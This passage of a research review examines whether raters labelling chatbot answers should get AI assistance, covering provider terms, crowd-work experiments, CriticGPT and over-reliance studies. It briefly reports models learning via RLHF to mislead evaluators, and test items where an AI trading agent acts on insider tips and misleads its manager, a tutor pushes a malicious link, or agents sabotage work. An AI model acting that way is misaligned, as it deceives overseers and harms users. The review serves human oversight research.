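Developers may also have a contractual reason to keep raters away from other companies' chatbots. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individual users, forbid using output to develop models that compete with OpenAI or presenting output as human-generated. A rater who pastes the medication pair into ChatGPT and submits its choice to a rival developer arguably does both. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bar business customers from training competing models or supporting anyone else's attempt to do so. The April 2025 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* also ruled out using the service to develop competing models. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Muir, Burnat and Joinson (2026) compared five providers' terms as of November 2025 and found that they differed substantially in strictness and specificity.

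It isn't clear how these rules apply to a preference label. The label is close to being output if the rater copied a verdict. If the rater read a critique and then decided, the label records a person's decision, though the developer may still have "used" output to get it. Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* allows customers to build non-competing tools such as sentiment analyzers, but prohibits building general-purpose chatbots and using outputs as training targets. It doesn't mention raters who consult Claude, Anthropic's chatbot.

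In the May 2025 version of its agreement with business customers, OpenAI made an exception for models that mainly classify or organize data, if the customer doesn't distribute or sell them. A reward model that the customer only uses internally might qualify, but a chatbot the customer trains on that model's scores could still compete with OpenAI's products.

These terms justify some restrictions on assistance, but not a general ban. They give a developer no reason to withhold its own model from raters, and they may not restrict a developer whose product doesn't compete with the provider's. But they make undeclared assistance riskier, because a developer that doesn't know which chatbots its raters used can't tell which providers' terms apply.

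### An experiment with requests and hurdles

In July 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues tested compliance with a ban on LLM use. They paid workers on Prolific to summarize abstracts of medical papers in about 100 words, and chose this task because it is laborious for people and easy for LLMs. They first had 168 workers do it without any instructions about LLMs. Using a text classifier trained on older human summaries and on summaries by ChatGPT and GPT-4, they estimated that LLMs wrote about a third of the new summaries.

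For the main experiment, they randomly divided 720 workers into nine groups. Three groups read no request about LLMs, three read an indirect request to use their own words, and three read the direct request not to use ChatGPT or other AI models. In each set of three, one group saw the abstract as ordinary text, one saw it as an image, and one worked on a page that disabled copying and pasting. Afterwards the researchers asked everyone whether they had used AI, and promised that the answer would not affect their pay or accounts. Each cell in the table shows the classifier's estimate of LLM use, in percent, followed by the percentage of workers who admitted it.

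| Request | No hurdle | Abstract as image | Copy-paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 / 15.8 | 21.5 / 10.4 | 24.1 / 4.9 |
| Indirect | 28.5 / 13.2 | 19.8 / 6.6 | 19.3 / 3.6 |
| Direct | 24.0 / 3.0 | 15.9 / 6.6 | 15.8 / 9.1 |

Combining a direct request with either hurdle cut estimated use from 27.6 percent to about 16 percent. Across all nine groups, the direct request and both hurdles each made a statistically significant difference, but the indirect request did not. Each group had only about 80 workers, so the estimates for individual groups are much less certain. For example, the fall from 27.6 to 24.0 percent after a direct request without a hurdle could easily be chance.

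The request also lowered the quality of the summaries, measured by the share of essential keywords they kept from the abstract, such as those naming the patients, the treatment and the outcome. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, the version later published in *Communications of the ACM*, reports that a direct request reduced keyword retention by 5.8 percent. Summaries that looked LLM-written kept 40.1 percent of the keywords, compared with 31.2 percent for those that looked human. Lower LLM use doesn't fully explain the drop, though, because it was similar among the summaries that looked human. The researchers suspect that the request made workers reluctant to reuse phrases from the abstract, even though that is a legitimate way to summarize.

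That published version also argues that the findings apply broadly to crowd work, including multiple-choice questions, because LLMs are increasingly capable, workers save time by using them, and many workers are good with software. The argument about incentives is reasonable, but the experiment only measured writing. Raters comparing two sentences are probably less tempted to use a chatbot, since they can choose faster without it, but raters comparing two long answers about tax law may be as tempted as workers doing a writing task.

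The hurdles would probably work less well for pairwise choices. A worker who can't paste has to retype a whole summary, while a rater who has consulted a chatbot only has to click A or B. Disabling copying still makes it harder to get the two answers into the chatbot, but the rater can take a screenshot instead. The researchers noted at the time that new tools could already read images and respond to text a user had merely selected. A classifier also needs text, so a developer who collects only clicks could not repeat the measurement to check whether the ban was working.

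The loss of keywords applies least to preference labels, because raters who only choose between answers have no phrases to avoid. If a ban makes their labels worse, it will be because they miss errors that an assistant would have pointed out.

### Whether a ban ends use or hides it

Critics say that a ban teaches people to conceal assistance, and part of the experiment supports them. Without a hurdle, the direct request cut admitted use from 15.8 to 3.0 percent, a statistically significant drop. The classifier's estimate barely changed, so most of the workers who stopped admitting LLM use were apparently still using LLMs. Velutharambath and colleagues add that a warning might give some workers the idea of using an LLM.

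In the groups that couldn't copy and paste, by contrast, the direct request lowered estimated use from 24.1 to 15.8 percent, while admitted use rose from 4.9 to 9.1 percent. The rise is small enough to be chance, but it gives no sign that the request led people to hide their use.

The medication pair can illustrate the effect on a dataset. Suppose the rates in the table held for raters, everyone who admitted using AI had really used it, and the developer threw out their labels. Suppose also that 73 percent of unassisted raters and 27 percent of assisted raters choose A. With no request and no hurdle, about 67 percent of the remaining labels would favor A. With only a direct request, the figure would be 63 percent, further from the unassisted rate of 73 percent, because more assisted labels would stay in the dataset unnoticed. With a direct request and no copy-paste, it would be about 70 percent.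 On these assumptions, a prohibition alone is worse than no rule, and a prohibition with a hurdle and a safe way to admit using AI is better than either. The figures come from small groups and a different task, so the ranking of the three options is more informative than the size of the differences.

Some workers don't disclose AI assistance even when it is permitted, so a critic of bans can't assume that a developer who permits it will learn about all of it. In the group with no request and no hurdle, the classifier estimated almost twice as much LLM use as workers admitted. Across the whole experiment, 31 workers showed stricter signs of use, such as implausibly fast work or traces of the ChatGPT website in pasted text. Only 11 of them admitted using AI, despite the promise that they would lose nothing.

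Uneven compliance also puts honest raters at a disadvantage. Workers who admitted LLM use in the experiment took 21.9 percent less time than the others. If a developer pays by the item, someone who saves that much time earns 28 percent more per hour. Raters who follow a ban may eventually conclude that they can't afford to comply.

Velutharambath and colleagues suggest laboratory studies or supervised online sessions when authentic human judgment is crucial and preventive measures aren't enough. One researcher in their survey preferred a small in-house group with regular random checks. These arrangements address much of the objection about hidden use, but they are slow and expensive, and few developers could run them for hundreds of thousands of comparisons. A developer who needs a few thousand reliably unassisted labels to check an assistant or measure its influence could collect those under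 supervision and apply a looser rule to the rest.

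## Evidence that assistance improves judgments of fact

A rater who follows a ban on AI help can still submit a label that contradicts their own preference. The 73 raters in 100 who chose the answer with the 6-gram dose, an overdose, probably wanted a correct answer, but they couldn't tell which one was correct and chose the one that read better. On such questions, an unassisted label mostly measures how convincing an answer is to someone who can't check it, and training on these labels makes chatbots more convincing. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, warned that a model could learn to give answers that look good to evaluators but have systematic flaws that exploit human biases.

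*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) trained models with a reward that depended only on correctness, meaning a right answer to a question or a program that passed every test. The models became more correct, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the training did not improve the models' explanations, so evaluators often found the answers unconvincing and marked themselves unsure. If those evaluators had supplied the training labels, a model might have earned more reward by improving its explanations than by giving more correct answers.

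Advocates of assistance conclude that raters need help with hard tasks. This follows only if the help corrects more mistakes than it causes, and researchers have mainly tested whether it does on questions of fact.

### From amplification to CriticGPT

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification, a method for training AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly, such as designing a transit system. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current AI system answer those, and the person combines the answers. The system then learns to give the combined answer by itself, which makes its copies more useful in the next round. The experiments used five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and showed that this kind of training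 can work. But a hand-written program took the person's place, so the experiments did not show that people can split real questions well.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed a version closer to RLHF, called recursive reward modeling. An AI system trained in one round helps a user evaluate the system in the next. If the new system writes a novel, for example, the earlier one might summarize the plot and check the grammar so the user can judge the book without reading all of it. The proposal assumes that evaluating something is easier than producing it. The paper left open whether an early assistant's mistakes would lead to larger ones in later rounds.

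Saunders and colleagues asked raters to read summaries of a text and list as many flaws as they could find. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques written by a model, which they could adopt or edit. The assisted raters found about 50 percent more flaws. But accepting bad suggestions would also produce longer lists, so the researchers included summaries whose writers had deliberately hidden a flaw. Assisted raters found the hidden flaw 45 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for unassisted raters. Those writers judged 71 percent of the assisted critiques valid and 73 percent of the unassisted ones, so the assisted lists were longer without being much less accurate. Assistance also lowered the average rating of model-written summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

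OpenAI then applied the idea to the data it used to train ChatGPT. It trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to criticize code, which required code with known bugs. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid raters with programming experience to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The raters described each bug as if they had caught it in a review, and checked that an existing AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then compared several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could tell a critique that found it from one that only sounded expert. The researchers used these comparisons to train CriticGPT by RLHF.

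To compare CriticGPT with people, the researchers had other raters from the same pool review the altered code. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and took about 50 minutes per review, but they caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than CriticGPT did. Even ordinary ChatGPT caught more than they did. The researchers attributed this mainly to shorter reviews, and then to gaps in the reviewers' knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. CriticGPT had trained mostly on inserted bugs, which probably gave it an advantage, so the researchers also used code with mistakes that ChatGPT had made itself and a rater had caught.

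On this second set they tested teams, in which raters started from a critique written by CriticGPT and could delete, edit or add comments. The teams' critiques covered the serious problems much more completely than those of people working alone. They also contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own critiques, although more than those of unassisted people. But the teams did not catch more bugs than CriticGPT alone. People mainly helped by removing false alarms, which matters if a false alarm would make a rater reject good code.

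OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reported that a second rater preferred critiques from a person working with an AI critic over those from an unassisted person more than 60 percent of the time. The company said it was starting to build similar critics into its labeling process, which would make them assistance that it provides to raters.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which weren't code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique in view, and in 24 percent of cases found that the problem substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater disagreed that strongly 6 percent of the time. The comparison is biased in the critic's favor, because these reviewers saw only answers the critic had flagged and may have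 accepted some false criticisms. But it suggests that raters working alone had approved many answers with real faults.

### The fact-checking study

Jain and colleagues could measure accuracy more directly because their task had right answers. They collected 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters trained in fact-checking classified each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the majority verdict became the reference label.

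The researchers then asked 475 people from Prolific, selected for general competence rather than skill at checking facts, to judge the same sentences. These raters could search the web but had no AI assistant. Their individual ratings matched the reference label 75.1 percent of the time, and taking the majority vote of several ratings per sentence raised this to 80.6 percent. An AI fact-checker built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, reached 87.7 percent.

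The AI system was less reliable on some sentences than on others, which a developer might overlook by choosing it on these totals alone. Low confidence helped identify the less reliable answers. The system checked each sentence 50 times, each time splitting it into claims, searching the web, selecting quotations and reaching a verdict. The researchers discarded badly formatted attempts, then took the majority verdict as the system's answer and the share of remaining attempts with that verdict as its confidence. For example, if 40 attempts remained and 24 of them ended in a verdict of "accurate", the answer was "accurate" with a confidence of 0.6.

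Hybridization means taking the AI system's judgment on some items and the human's on others. Jain and colleagues used the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was above 0.62, and the human majority everywhere else. This left 280 sentences to the humans, who were right on 71.3 percent of them, while the AI system was right on 60.5 percent. The change in overall accuracy is therefore

280 × (0.713 − 0.605) / 1,918 ≈ 0.016

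The humans got about 30 more of these sentences right than the AI system would have, which raised accuracy over the whole set from 87.7 to 89.3 percent. On the other 1,638 sentences, the published totals imply that the AI system was right about 92 percent of the time and the human majority about 82 percent. Human raters could improve on a system that was much better overall, but only because its confidence scores could be used to identify the items where they were better.

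The researchers admit that they did not set the threshold on separate data. They chose 0.62 because it was among the best values for these same sentences, so 89.3 percent may be slightly too high. A range of other thresholds also beat the AI system alone, so the improvement is unlikely to come from a lucky choice. It is more doubtful that the method works as well elsewhere. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found across several tasks that assisted raters corrected fewer of the AI's errors and that hybridization added little over the better single source.

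### Quotations or a verdict

The 280 low-confidence sentences are a hard test for an assistant, because it judged them less accurately than the people it was supposed to help. In a second wave, ten separate groups of about 72 raters judged these sentences and others on which the AI system had somewhat higher confidence. One group had no help, and the other nine saw different parts of the assistant's output, such as search results, quotations or verdicts. One of these nine saw a "debate", in which one write-up argued that the sentence was accurate and another argued that it was inaccurate.

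Evidence-only assistance, which provided search results and selected quotations, was the only kind that significantly improved accuracy on the 280 sentences. It raised individual accuracy from 67.3 to 73.3 percent. Accuracy was 68.7 percent with search results without the quotations, and 64.9 percent with the debate. Jain and colleagues separated the sentences the AI system had judged correctly from those it had judged wrongly to see why the verdicts helped so little. The table shows the percentage of correct ratings in three of the groups.

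| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3 | 71.3 | 61.5 |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3 | 79.3 | 64.0 |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8 | 86 | about 45 |

The last figure follows from the others in its row and the AI system's 60.5 percent accuracy. Raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts did best when the AI system was right. When it was wrong, many of them accepted its verdict and made errors they would have avoided alone, and the drop in their accuracy was statistically significant. This over-reliance canceled most of the benefit.

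Quotations helped when the AI system was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the evidence may be useful even when the conclusion is wrong. For the medication pair, an assistant might find the correct leaflet but misread it and conclude that 6 grams is safe. A rater who saw only the leaflet's line about a 4-gram limit could still reach the right answer, but a rater who also saw the conclusion might not read the line.

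Verdicts shown with a confidence score but no reasoning also led to over-reliance. A verdict alone produced a smaller drop that narrowly missed statistical significance, so the experiment doesn't establish that showing only a verdict avoids over-reliance. Debate avoided over-reliance, but it also didn't help when the AI system was right. It gave raters twice as much text as the next-longest version, and they may have ignored it. The AI system also hadn't been trained to argue both sides, so this was a weak test of debate.

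The best form of assistance depends on how often the assistant is right. Compared with quotations alone, adding reasoning and verdicts raised raters' accuracy by about 7 points where the assistant was right and lowered it by about 19 points where it was wrong. If those effects held on other items, the fuller version would give higher overall accuracy only when the assistant was right more than 19/(19 + 7), or about 73 percent, of the time. It was right on 60.5 percent of these sentences. A stronger assistant or an easier set of items could therefore favor verdicts, but hybridization already removes the easier items and leaves raters with those on which the assistant's verdicts are least reliable.

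The statistical evidence that verdicts with reasoning mislead raters is stronger than the evidence that quotations help. Random variation alone would produce a drop that large less than 0.1 percent of the time. It would produce the overall gain from quotations 2.3 percent of the time, but the researchers compared nine forms of assistance with the unassisted group. If none had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one result that extreme would be about 19 percent.

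Extra effort alone probably does not explain the gain. Every form of assistance slowed raters down, but raters took longest with search results that had no selected quotations, and those results barely improved accuracy. In a related experiment, the researchers offered raters a bonus equal to the hourly rate for getting at least 80 percent of their ratings right. The bonus did not significantly raise accuracy overall, with or without assistance, and raters who saw reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them. Quotations no longer gave a statistically significant advantage.

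### Raters with more practice

The groups in the second wave were too small to give each sentence enough ratings for a useful majority vote, so Jain and colleagues ran the evidence-only version again with 264 people. The majority vote of these participants was right on 84.5 percent of the 280 sentences. Combining their votes with the AI system's verdicts on the remaining sentences gave an overall accuracy of 91.3 percent, the best result in the study.

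The quotations may not account for all of the rise from 89.3 to 91.3 percent. The extra run was open to people who had taken part before, while the 89.3 percent came from raters in the first wave. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice could have contributed.

A third wave gives a fairer comparison, because the assisted and unassisted raters came from the same, now more experienced, pool. Individual unassisted raters were 82.7 percent accurate on the full set of sentences, compared with 75.1 percent in the first wave. On the 280 low-confidence sentences they reached 74.1 percent, slightly more than raters with quotations in the second wave. Quotations no longer made a significant difference. The fullest form of assistance, which included reasoning, verdicts and confidence, reduced accuracy on these sentences to 70.0 percent.

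Hybridization still improved on the AI system's accuracy of 87.7 percent. Overall accuracy was 90.3 percent with unassisted majority votes, 90.5 percent with quotations and 88.9 percent with the fullest form of assistance. Quotations therefore added 0.2 percentage points when both assisted and unassisted raters had practice, compared with 2 points earlier. The third wave had fewer ratings per sentence, so the two differences aren't strictly comparable, but practice probably accounts for a good part of the earlier gain.

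One plausible explanation is that experienced raters had learned to find good sources themselves. Quotations would then add little to what they found, while a wrong verdict could still mislead them. The better raters may also have been more likely to come back. Either way, a test on newcomers is a poor guide to how assistance will affect people who rate for months. A developer who introduces an assistant would have to keep comparing assisted and unassisted work as raters gain experience.

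### From accurate sentences to preference labels

This study measures accuracy as agreement with three trained fact-checkers. Their judgments approximate what raters would conclude with more skill and time, so this standard suits labels meant as evidence about facts, but not those meant to record how ordinary readers react.

A preference label also covers more than one sentence, but the researchers checked individual sentences because good reference labels for whole answers are harder to collect. Suppose one of two answers contains a factual error, and a rater who cares most about accuracy judges each answer separately, independently being right about each with probability q. If only one answer seems accurate, the rater picks it. If both seem accurate or both seem wrong, the rater picks the warmer one. When the answer with the error is warmer, as in the medication pair, the rater picks the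 correct answer only by judging both correctly, which has probability q². When the correct answer is warmer, the rater picks it unless they misjudge both, so the probability of picking it is 1 − (1 − q)².

With evidence-only assistance, q rose from 0.673 to 0.733 in the second wave. In this simple model, that increase would raise the share of raters choosing the correct answer from 45 to 54 percent when the wrong answer is warmer. A reward model trained on those labels would switch from favoring the wrong answer to favoring the correct one. When the correct answer is warmer, the share would rise only from 89 to 93 percent, and the reward model would favor the correct answer with or without assistance. A modest improvement in fact-checking may therefore matter most for errors in attractive answers, which unassisted raters are most likely to reward.

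The model assumes that the rater puts accuracy first. The fact-checking study can't test that assumption, because no trained fact-checker can supply a reference label for how much warmth should count. The study's scoring of uncertainty also suits preference labels poorly. It counted "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer, but in a preference project that answer could usefully indicate that the pair needs an expert.

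Saunders and colleagues had no reference label when they first tested assistance on comparisons between answers, so they used the combined judgment of five unassisted people as the truth. Critiques written by people brought individual raters significantly closer to that standard, while critiques written by the model produced only small improvements that could have been chance. The researchers gave up the experiment because it needed so much labeling. Under such a standard, a rater can also be marked wrong because a critique helped them. If 73 percent of unassisted raters prefer A in the medication pair, about 87 percent of five-person groups will vote for A, and a rater who used a critique to catch the overdose would usually count as wrong.

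None of these experiments trained one chatbot on assisted labels and another on unassisted labels to see which gave better answers. McAleese and colleagues call this the ideal test for critiques but found it too expensive. They assumed instead that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but acknowledged that it might not, because critics can remove some human biases from the labels and introduce new, consistent ones.

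## When assisted raters repeat the assistant's mistakes

A developer can get an AI system's judgment on any item without paying a rater. If human labels are meant to correct such systems, the most valuable labels are those on items the system gets wrong. Average accuracy is a poor measure of the quality of those labels, because an assistant can raise the average by helping raters where it is right while also leading them to repeat its errors.

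### Accuracy where the AI system is right and where it is wrong

Shi and colleagues measure human accuracy separately on the two kinds of item. Let a be the share of items that the AI system judges correctly. Let q₁ be human accuracy on those items, and q₀ human accuracy on the items the system gets wrong. Overall human accuracy is then

a × q₁ + (1 − a) × q₀

Suppose a developer has 100 pairs like the medication pair, in which one answer contains a factual error, and an AI system picks the better answer in 80 of them. The table uses invented numbers to show how many pairs the raters judge correctly.

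| | AI system right (80 pairs) | AI system wrong (20 pairs) | All 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted raters | 56 | 12 | 68 |
| Assisted raters | 72 | 5 | 77 |

Assistance raises the raters' overall accuracy from 68 to 77 percent, because most pairs are ones the AI system gets right, and on those the raters' accuracy (q₁) rises from 0.70 to 0.90. On the pairs the system gets wrong, their accuracy (q₀) falls from 0.60 to 0.25, so they correct 5 of its errors instead of 12. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would adopt the assistant, even though the assisted raters are less accurate than the system alone, which gets 80 of the 100 pairs right.

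Shi and colleagues describe the loss using an oracle, an imaginary procedure that picks the right answer whenever the humans or the AI system got it right. In the example, an oracle would get 92 pairs right with the unassisted labels and 85 with the assisted ones. No real procedure chooses that well, but the oracle's score is an upper limit for any rule that takes the human's answer on some items and the AI system's on others.

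The assisted labels contain fewer mistakes, 23 instead of 32, but 15 of the 23 fall on pairs that the assistant also got wrong, compared with 8 of the 32. If the assistant and the chatbot in training have the same weaknesses, the reward model will learn from those 15 labels to favor errors the chatbot already makes.

Average accuracy is still a sensible test when the assistant gives no verdict that the developer could use instead of the rater's, for example because it only finds sources. It is also what matters if the developer has decided to train only on the human labels, but that developer should still want to know where the remaining errors are.

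### Earlier research on people working with AI

Most experiments on assistance compare people who have it with people who don't. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) pools 370 results from 106 experiments that also measured how the AI did alone, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

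The same team's update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers 1,955 results, including experiments with newer generative systems. It reports differences in standard deviations so that results on different tasks can be compared. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but trailed by 0.35 whichever did better alone, people or AI. The team's 2024 figures, mostly from experiments with older kinds of AI, were 0.64 and 0.23.

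Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a measurement of the AI system working alone. The others could show that assistance helped people, but not whether the people added anything to the AI system. The results also varied widely between experiments, so the average is a weak basis for predicting the outcome of a particular rating project.

These averages also don't show why the combinations fall short. Raters can do worse than a good assistant by rejecting its correct advice, or fail to improve on it by accepting its wrong advice. These problems need opposite remedies, and telling them apart requires measuring q₁ and q₀ separately.

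### Two likely answers for uncertain items

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared the accuracy of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with that of unassisted people. The researchers assembled 1,886 items from nine sources, including factual questions, difficult science problems, reading comprehension on long stories, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times, and its most common answer counted as its judgment. On the 952 items kept for the main test, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9 percent of the time, and the majority vote of unassisted people was right 49.9 percent of the time. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 percent of items.

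The researchers then gave raters help on the items where GPT-5-mini was least confident, because human judgment should help most there. Raters saw the system's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 low-confidence test items, individual accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, slightly above the 37.7 percent the AI system achieved alone. Majority-vote accuracy rose less, from 35.2 to 38.5 percent.

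About two-thirds of the improvement came from items that the AI system got right. On those 46 items, accuracy rose from 43.5 to 60.9 percent. On the 76 items it got wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3 to 24.6 percent, an increase that could be due to chance. Raters usually adopted a suggestion whether the system was right (77 percent of cases) or wrong (61 percent). When the system was wrong, raters who rejected its suggestion were right 28.9 percent of the time. Those who adopted it were still right 22.0 percent of the time, presumably because one of the two answers on the screen was sometimes correct even when the system's main answer wasn't.

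Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but average accuracy on the 76 items did not fall below the unassisted level. The experiment supports only the weaker claim that the two suggested answers did not clearly help raters catch errors. The difference in gains between the two groups of items is also uncertain. It was about 12 points, and the published confidence intervals imply a margin of error of roughly 14 points.

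Over-reliance is easier to see on some individual items. On 15 of the 191 low-confidence items, both suggestions were wrong, and the unassisted majority was right but the assisted majority was wrong. Many of the 15 were tedious, such as deeply nested logical expressions that a careful person can work out, and the researchers think raters used the suggestion as a shortcut. But on another 18 items, the assisted majority was right even though both suggestions were wrong. With so few raters per item, chance probably accounts for some of the reversals.

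The comparison also has no truly unassisted group. The raters who saw no suggestions could search the internet and use other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on them exclusively. The researchers disabled copying and pasting but kept no record of which raters consulted a chatbot. If many did, the baseline includes undeclared assistance, and the experiment understates the effect of the suggestions.

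### A larger study with fewer corrections

Shi and colleagues found a clearer drop. In July and August 2026 they collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items from eight datasets, chosen to resemble the work of checking AI systems. Raters judged, for example, whether a statement about a culture was true, whether an AI system's message was deceptive, or whether a household robot should refuse a task. For each item, three raters worked without provided assistance, three had one form of assistance, and three had another. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the human judgment.

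For the first form, Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggested up to three candidate answers with brief reasons. The interface showed them in random order and hid the system's confidence, to discourage raters from just taking the first or favored answer. For the second form, Gemini 3 Flash Preview split the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater. The rater could edit everything and reviewed the final answer.

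| Form of assistance | All items | AI system right | AI system wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers (Sonnet) | 62.5 to 61.7 percent | up 7.3 points | 36.7 to 20.6 percent |
| Smaller questions (Gemini) | 62.5 to 64.5 percent | up 11.5 points | 36.2 to 21.8 percent |

Assistance made little difference to the overall figures, but assisted groups corrected fewer of the models' errors. The unassisted groups corrected about 500 of Sonnet's errors, while the groups that saw its candidate answers corrected about 280. For Gemini, the number fell from about 520 to about 320. The second form follows the pattern of the invented example. It raised average accuracy by 2 points but lowered the accuracy of an oracle choosing between Gemini and the human groups from 76.6 percent to about 71.

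Some of the lost corrections concerned safety. Unassisted groups judged detailed, unsafe plans for a household robot correctly 89.7 percent of the time, compared with 81.2 percent for groups given candidate answers and 84.9 percent for groups given smaller questions. Accuracy on safe plans rose, so both forms of help made raters more willing to let the robot go ahead.

One item illustrates how raters can defer to the assistant without being convinced. An AI trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips, then mentioned the tips in its report to its manager. The reference label was "not deceptive", and all three unassisted raters agreed. That label is debatable, since the report also denied that the agent had acted directly on the tips. One of Sonnet's candidate answers argued that the report tried to obscure the real basis for the trade, and all three raters who saw it called the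 report deceptive. They were 25 to 50 percent confident, compared with 50 to 75 percent for the unassisted raters.

The effect of assistance depended heavily on the task. Both forms raised accuracy by more than 30 points on a small set of questions about when it is appropriate to treat groups of people differently. Candidate answers lowered it by 26.3 points on questions that people can answer by searching the web. Neither assistant could search the web for these questions, but the versions of Sonnet and Gemini that set the benchmark could. Raters were apparently following an assistant that was much weaker than the system the researchers scored as right or wrong.

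Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons are observational. They collected data for the three conditions in separate studies, and their records don't establish that they assigned raters to conditions at random. Different kinds of people may have taken part in each. They also lacked the budget to test both forms of help with both AI systems, so a difference between the two rows of the table could come from the form of help or from the system that gave it.

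Differences between the groups of raters are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, however. The assisted groups' accuracy rose where the AI system was right and fell where it was wrong, as one would expect if raters were moving toward the system's answers. If these groups had contained weaker raters, their accuracy should have fallen on both kinds of item. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. These results are also not fully independent of the earlier ones, because Rishub Jain, the first author of the fact-checking study, led both this project and that of Xu and colleagues.

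### Who accepts wrong suggestions

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment whose main strength is random assignment. The researchers asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a figure "according to the AI", and participants judged whether it was correct. The researchers had in fact prepared the figures by hand, so they controlled which ones were wrong. Each person checked ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure.

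A week beforehand, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with a less favorable view of AI caught more of the wrong figures and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. The association remained after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about skeptical people may make them better checkers. Participants who had not taken the survey, the group closest to an ordinary pool of online raters, performed much like those with a favorable view. This suggests that a developer who recruits in the usual way will get fairly trusting raters.

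Skeptical raters had an unusual advantage in this task because four in seven of the scored suggestions were wrong. A rater who rejected both wrong and right suggestions 10 percentage points more often than a colleague would be 1.4 points more accurate here, but 8 points less accurate with an assistant that is right nine times in ten. When the assistant is usually right, choosing raters by average accuracy would therefore favor raters who trust it. A developer who uses the labels to correct an AI system might still prefer the skeptical rater, who catches more errors.

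Participants caught 82 percent of the figures with a wrong digit or similar slip and about 77 percent of those copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of the errors that required understanding the definitions behind the table. The people who missed errors were therefore not necessarily careless. A rater who lacks the knowledge to judge an item has little basis for resisting a suggestion about it, and those are the items for which developers most want assistance.

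### Whether a better interface would help

A defender of assistance can accept these results and argue that the losses may come from showing raters answers, which both forms of assistance in the Shi study did. Jain and colleagues had shown raters evidence without a verdict and found no measurable harm where the AI system was wrong.

Smaller changes to the display have had discouraging results. Xu and colleagues had noticed that raters tended to anchor on the first of two suggestions, even when the second was correct. Shi and colleagues randomized the order and hid the ranking, but raters still struggled to find the right candidate. On the dataset about deceptive messages, when the system's top answer was wrong but another candidate was right, only 11 percent of the raters who chose a candidate chose the correct one. Perhaps the system wrote more persuasive reasons for its top answer, or perhaps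 people are prone to the same errors as AI systems.

Splitting a question into parts has had more mixed results. Xu and colleagues tested an early version of this method on 17 low-confidence transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone, and the majority answer was wrong on all of them. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get its user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided the task into ten questions about gardening, the topic of the conversation, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

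Shi and colleagues revised the method so that the system had to explain how each smaller question related to the overall task. On a test set of transcripts in which AI agents might be sabotaging their work, raters were 71.7 percent accurate with this help and about 61 percent accurate without it. The redesign seems to have fixed a serious fault. But Gemini alone was also 71.7 percent accurate on those transcripts, so the help brought raters up to the assistant's level but no higher. Raters also had less to do in practice than the method is supposed to leave them. On the questions about cultures, Gemini answered 96 percent of the smaller questions, and in 86.5 percent of sessions it answered all of them.

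Seemingly neutral features of an interface can also discourage raters from disagreeing with the AI. Beck and colleagues required a randomly chosen half of their participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These participants accepted more of the AI's errors but also rejected fewer of its correct figures, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent compared with 66. The difference in accuracy disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have found nothing wrong with the requirement. In a preference project, asking raters for a written reason only when they disagree with the assistant would probably have a similar effect. The developer could avoid this by asking for a reason whether they agree or disagree.

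Shi and colleagues suggest having raters record their own judgment before they see any advice. They didn't test this, but it would at least preserve the unassisted answer if the rater later changed it.

### Whether training, pay or routing would help

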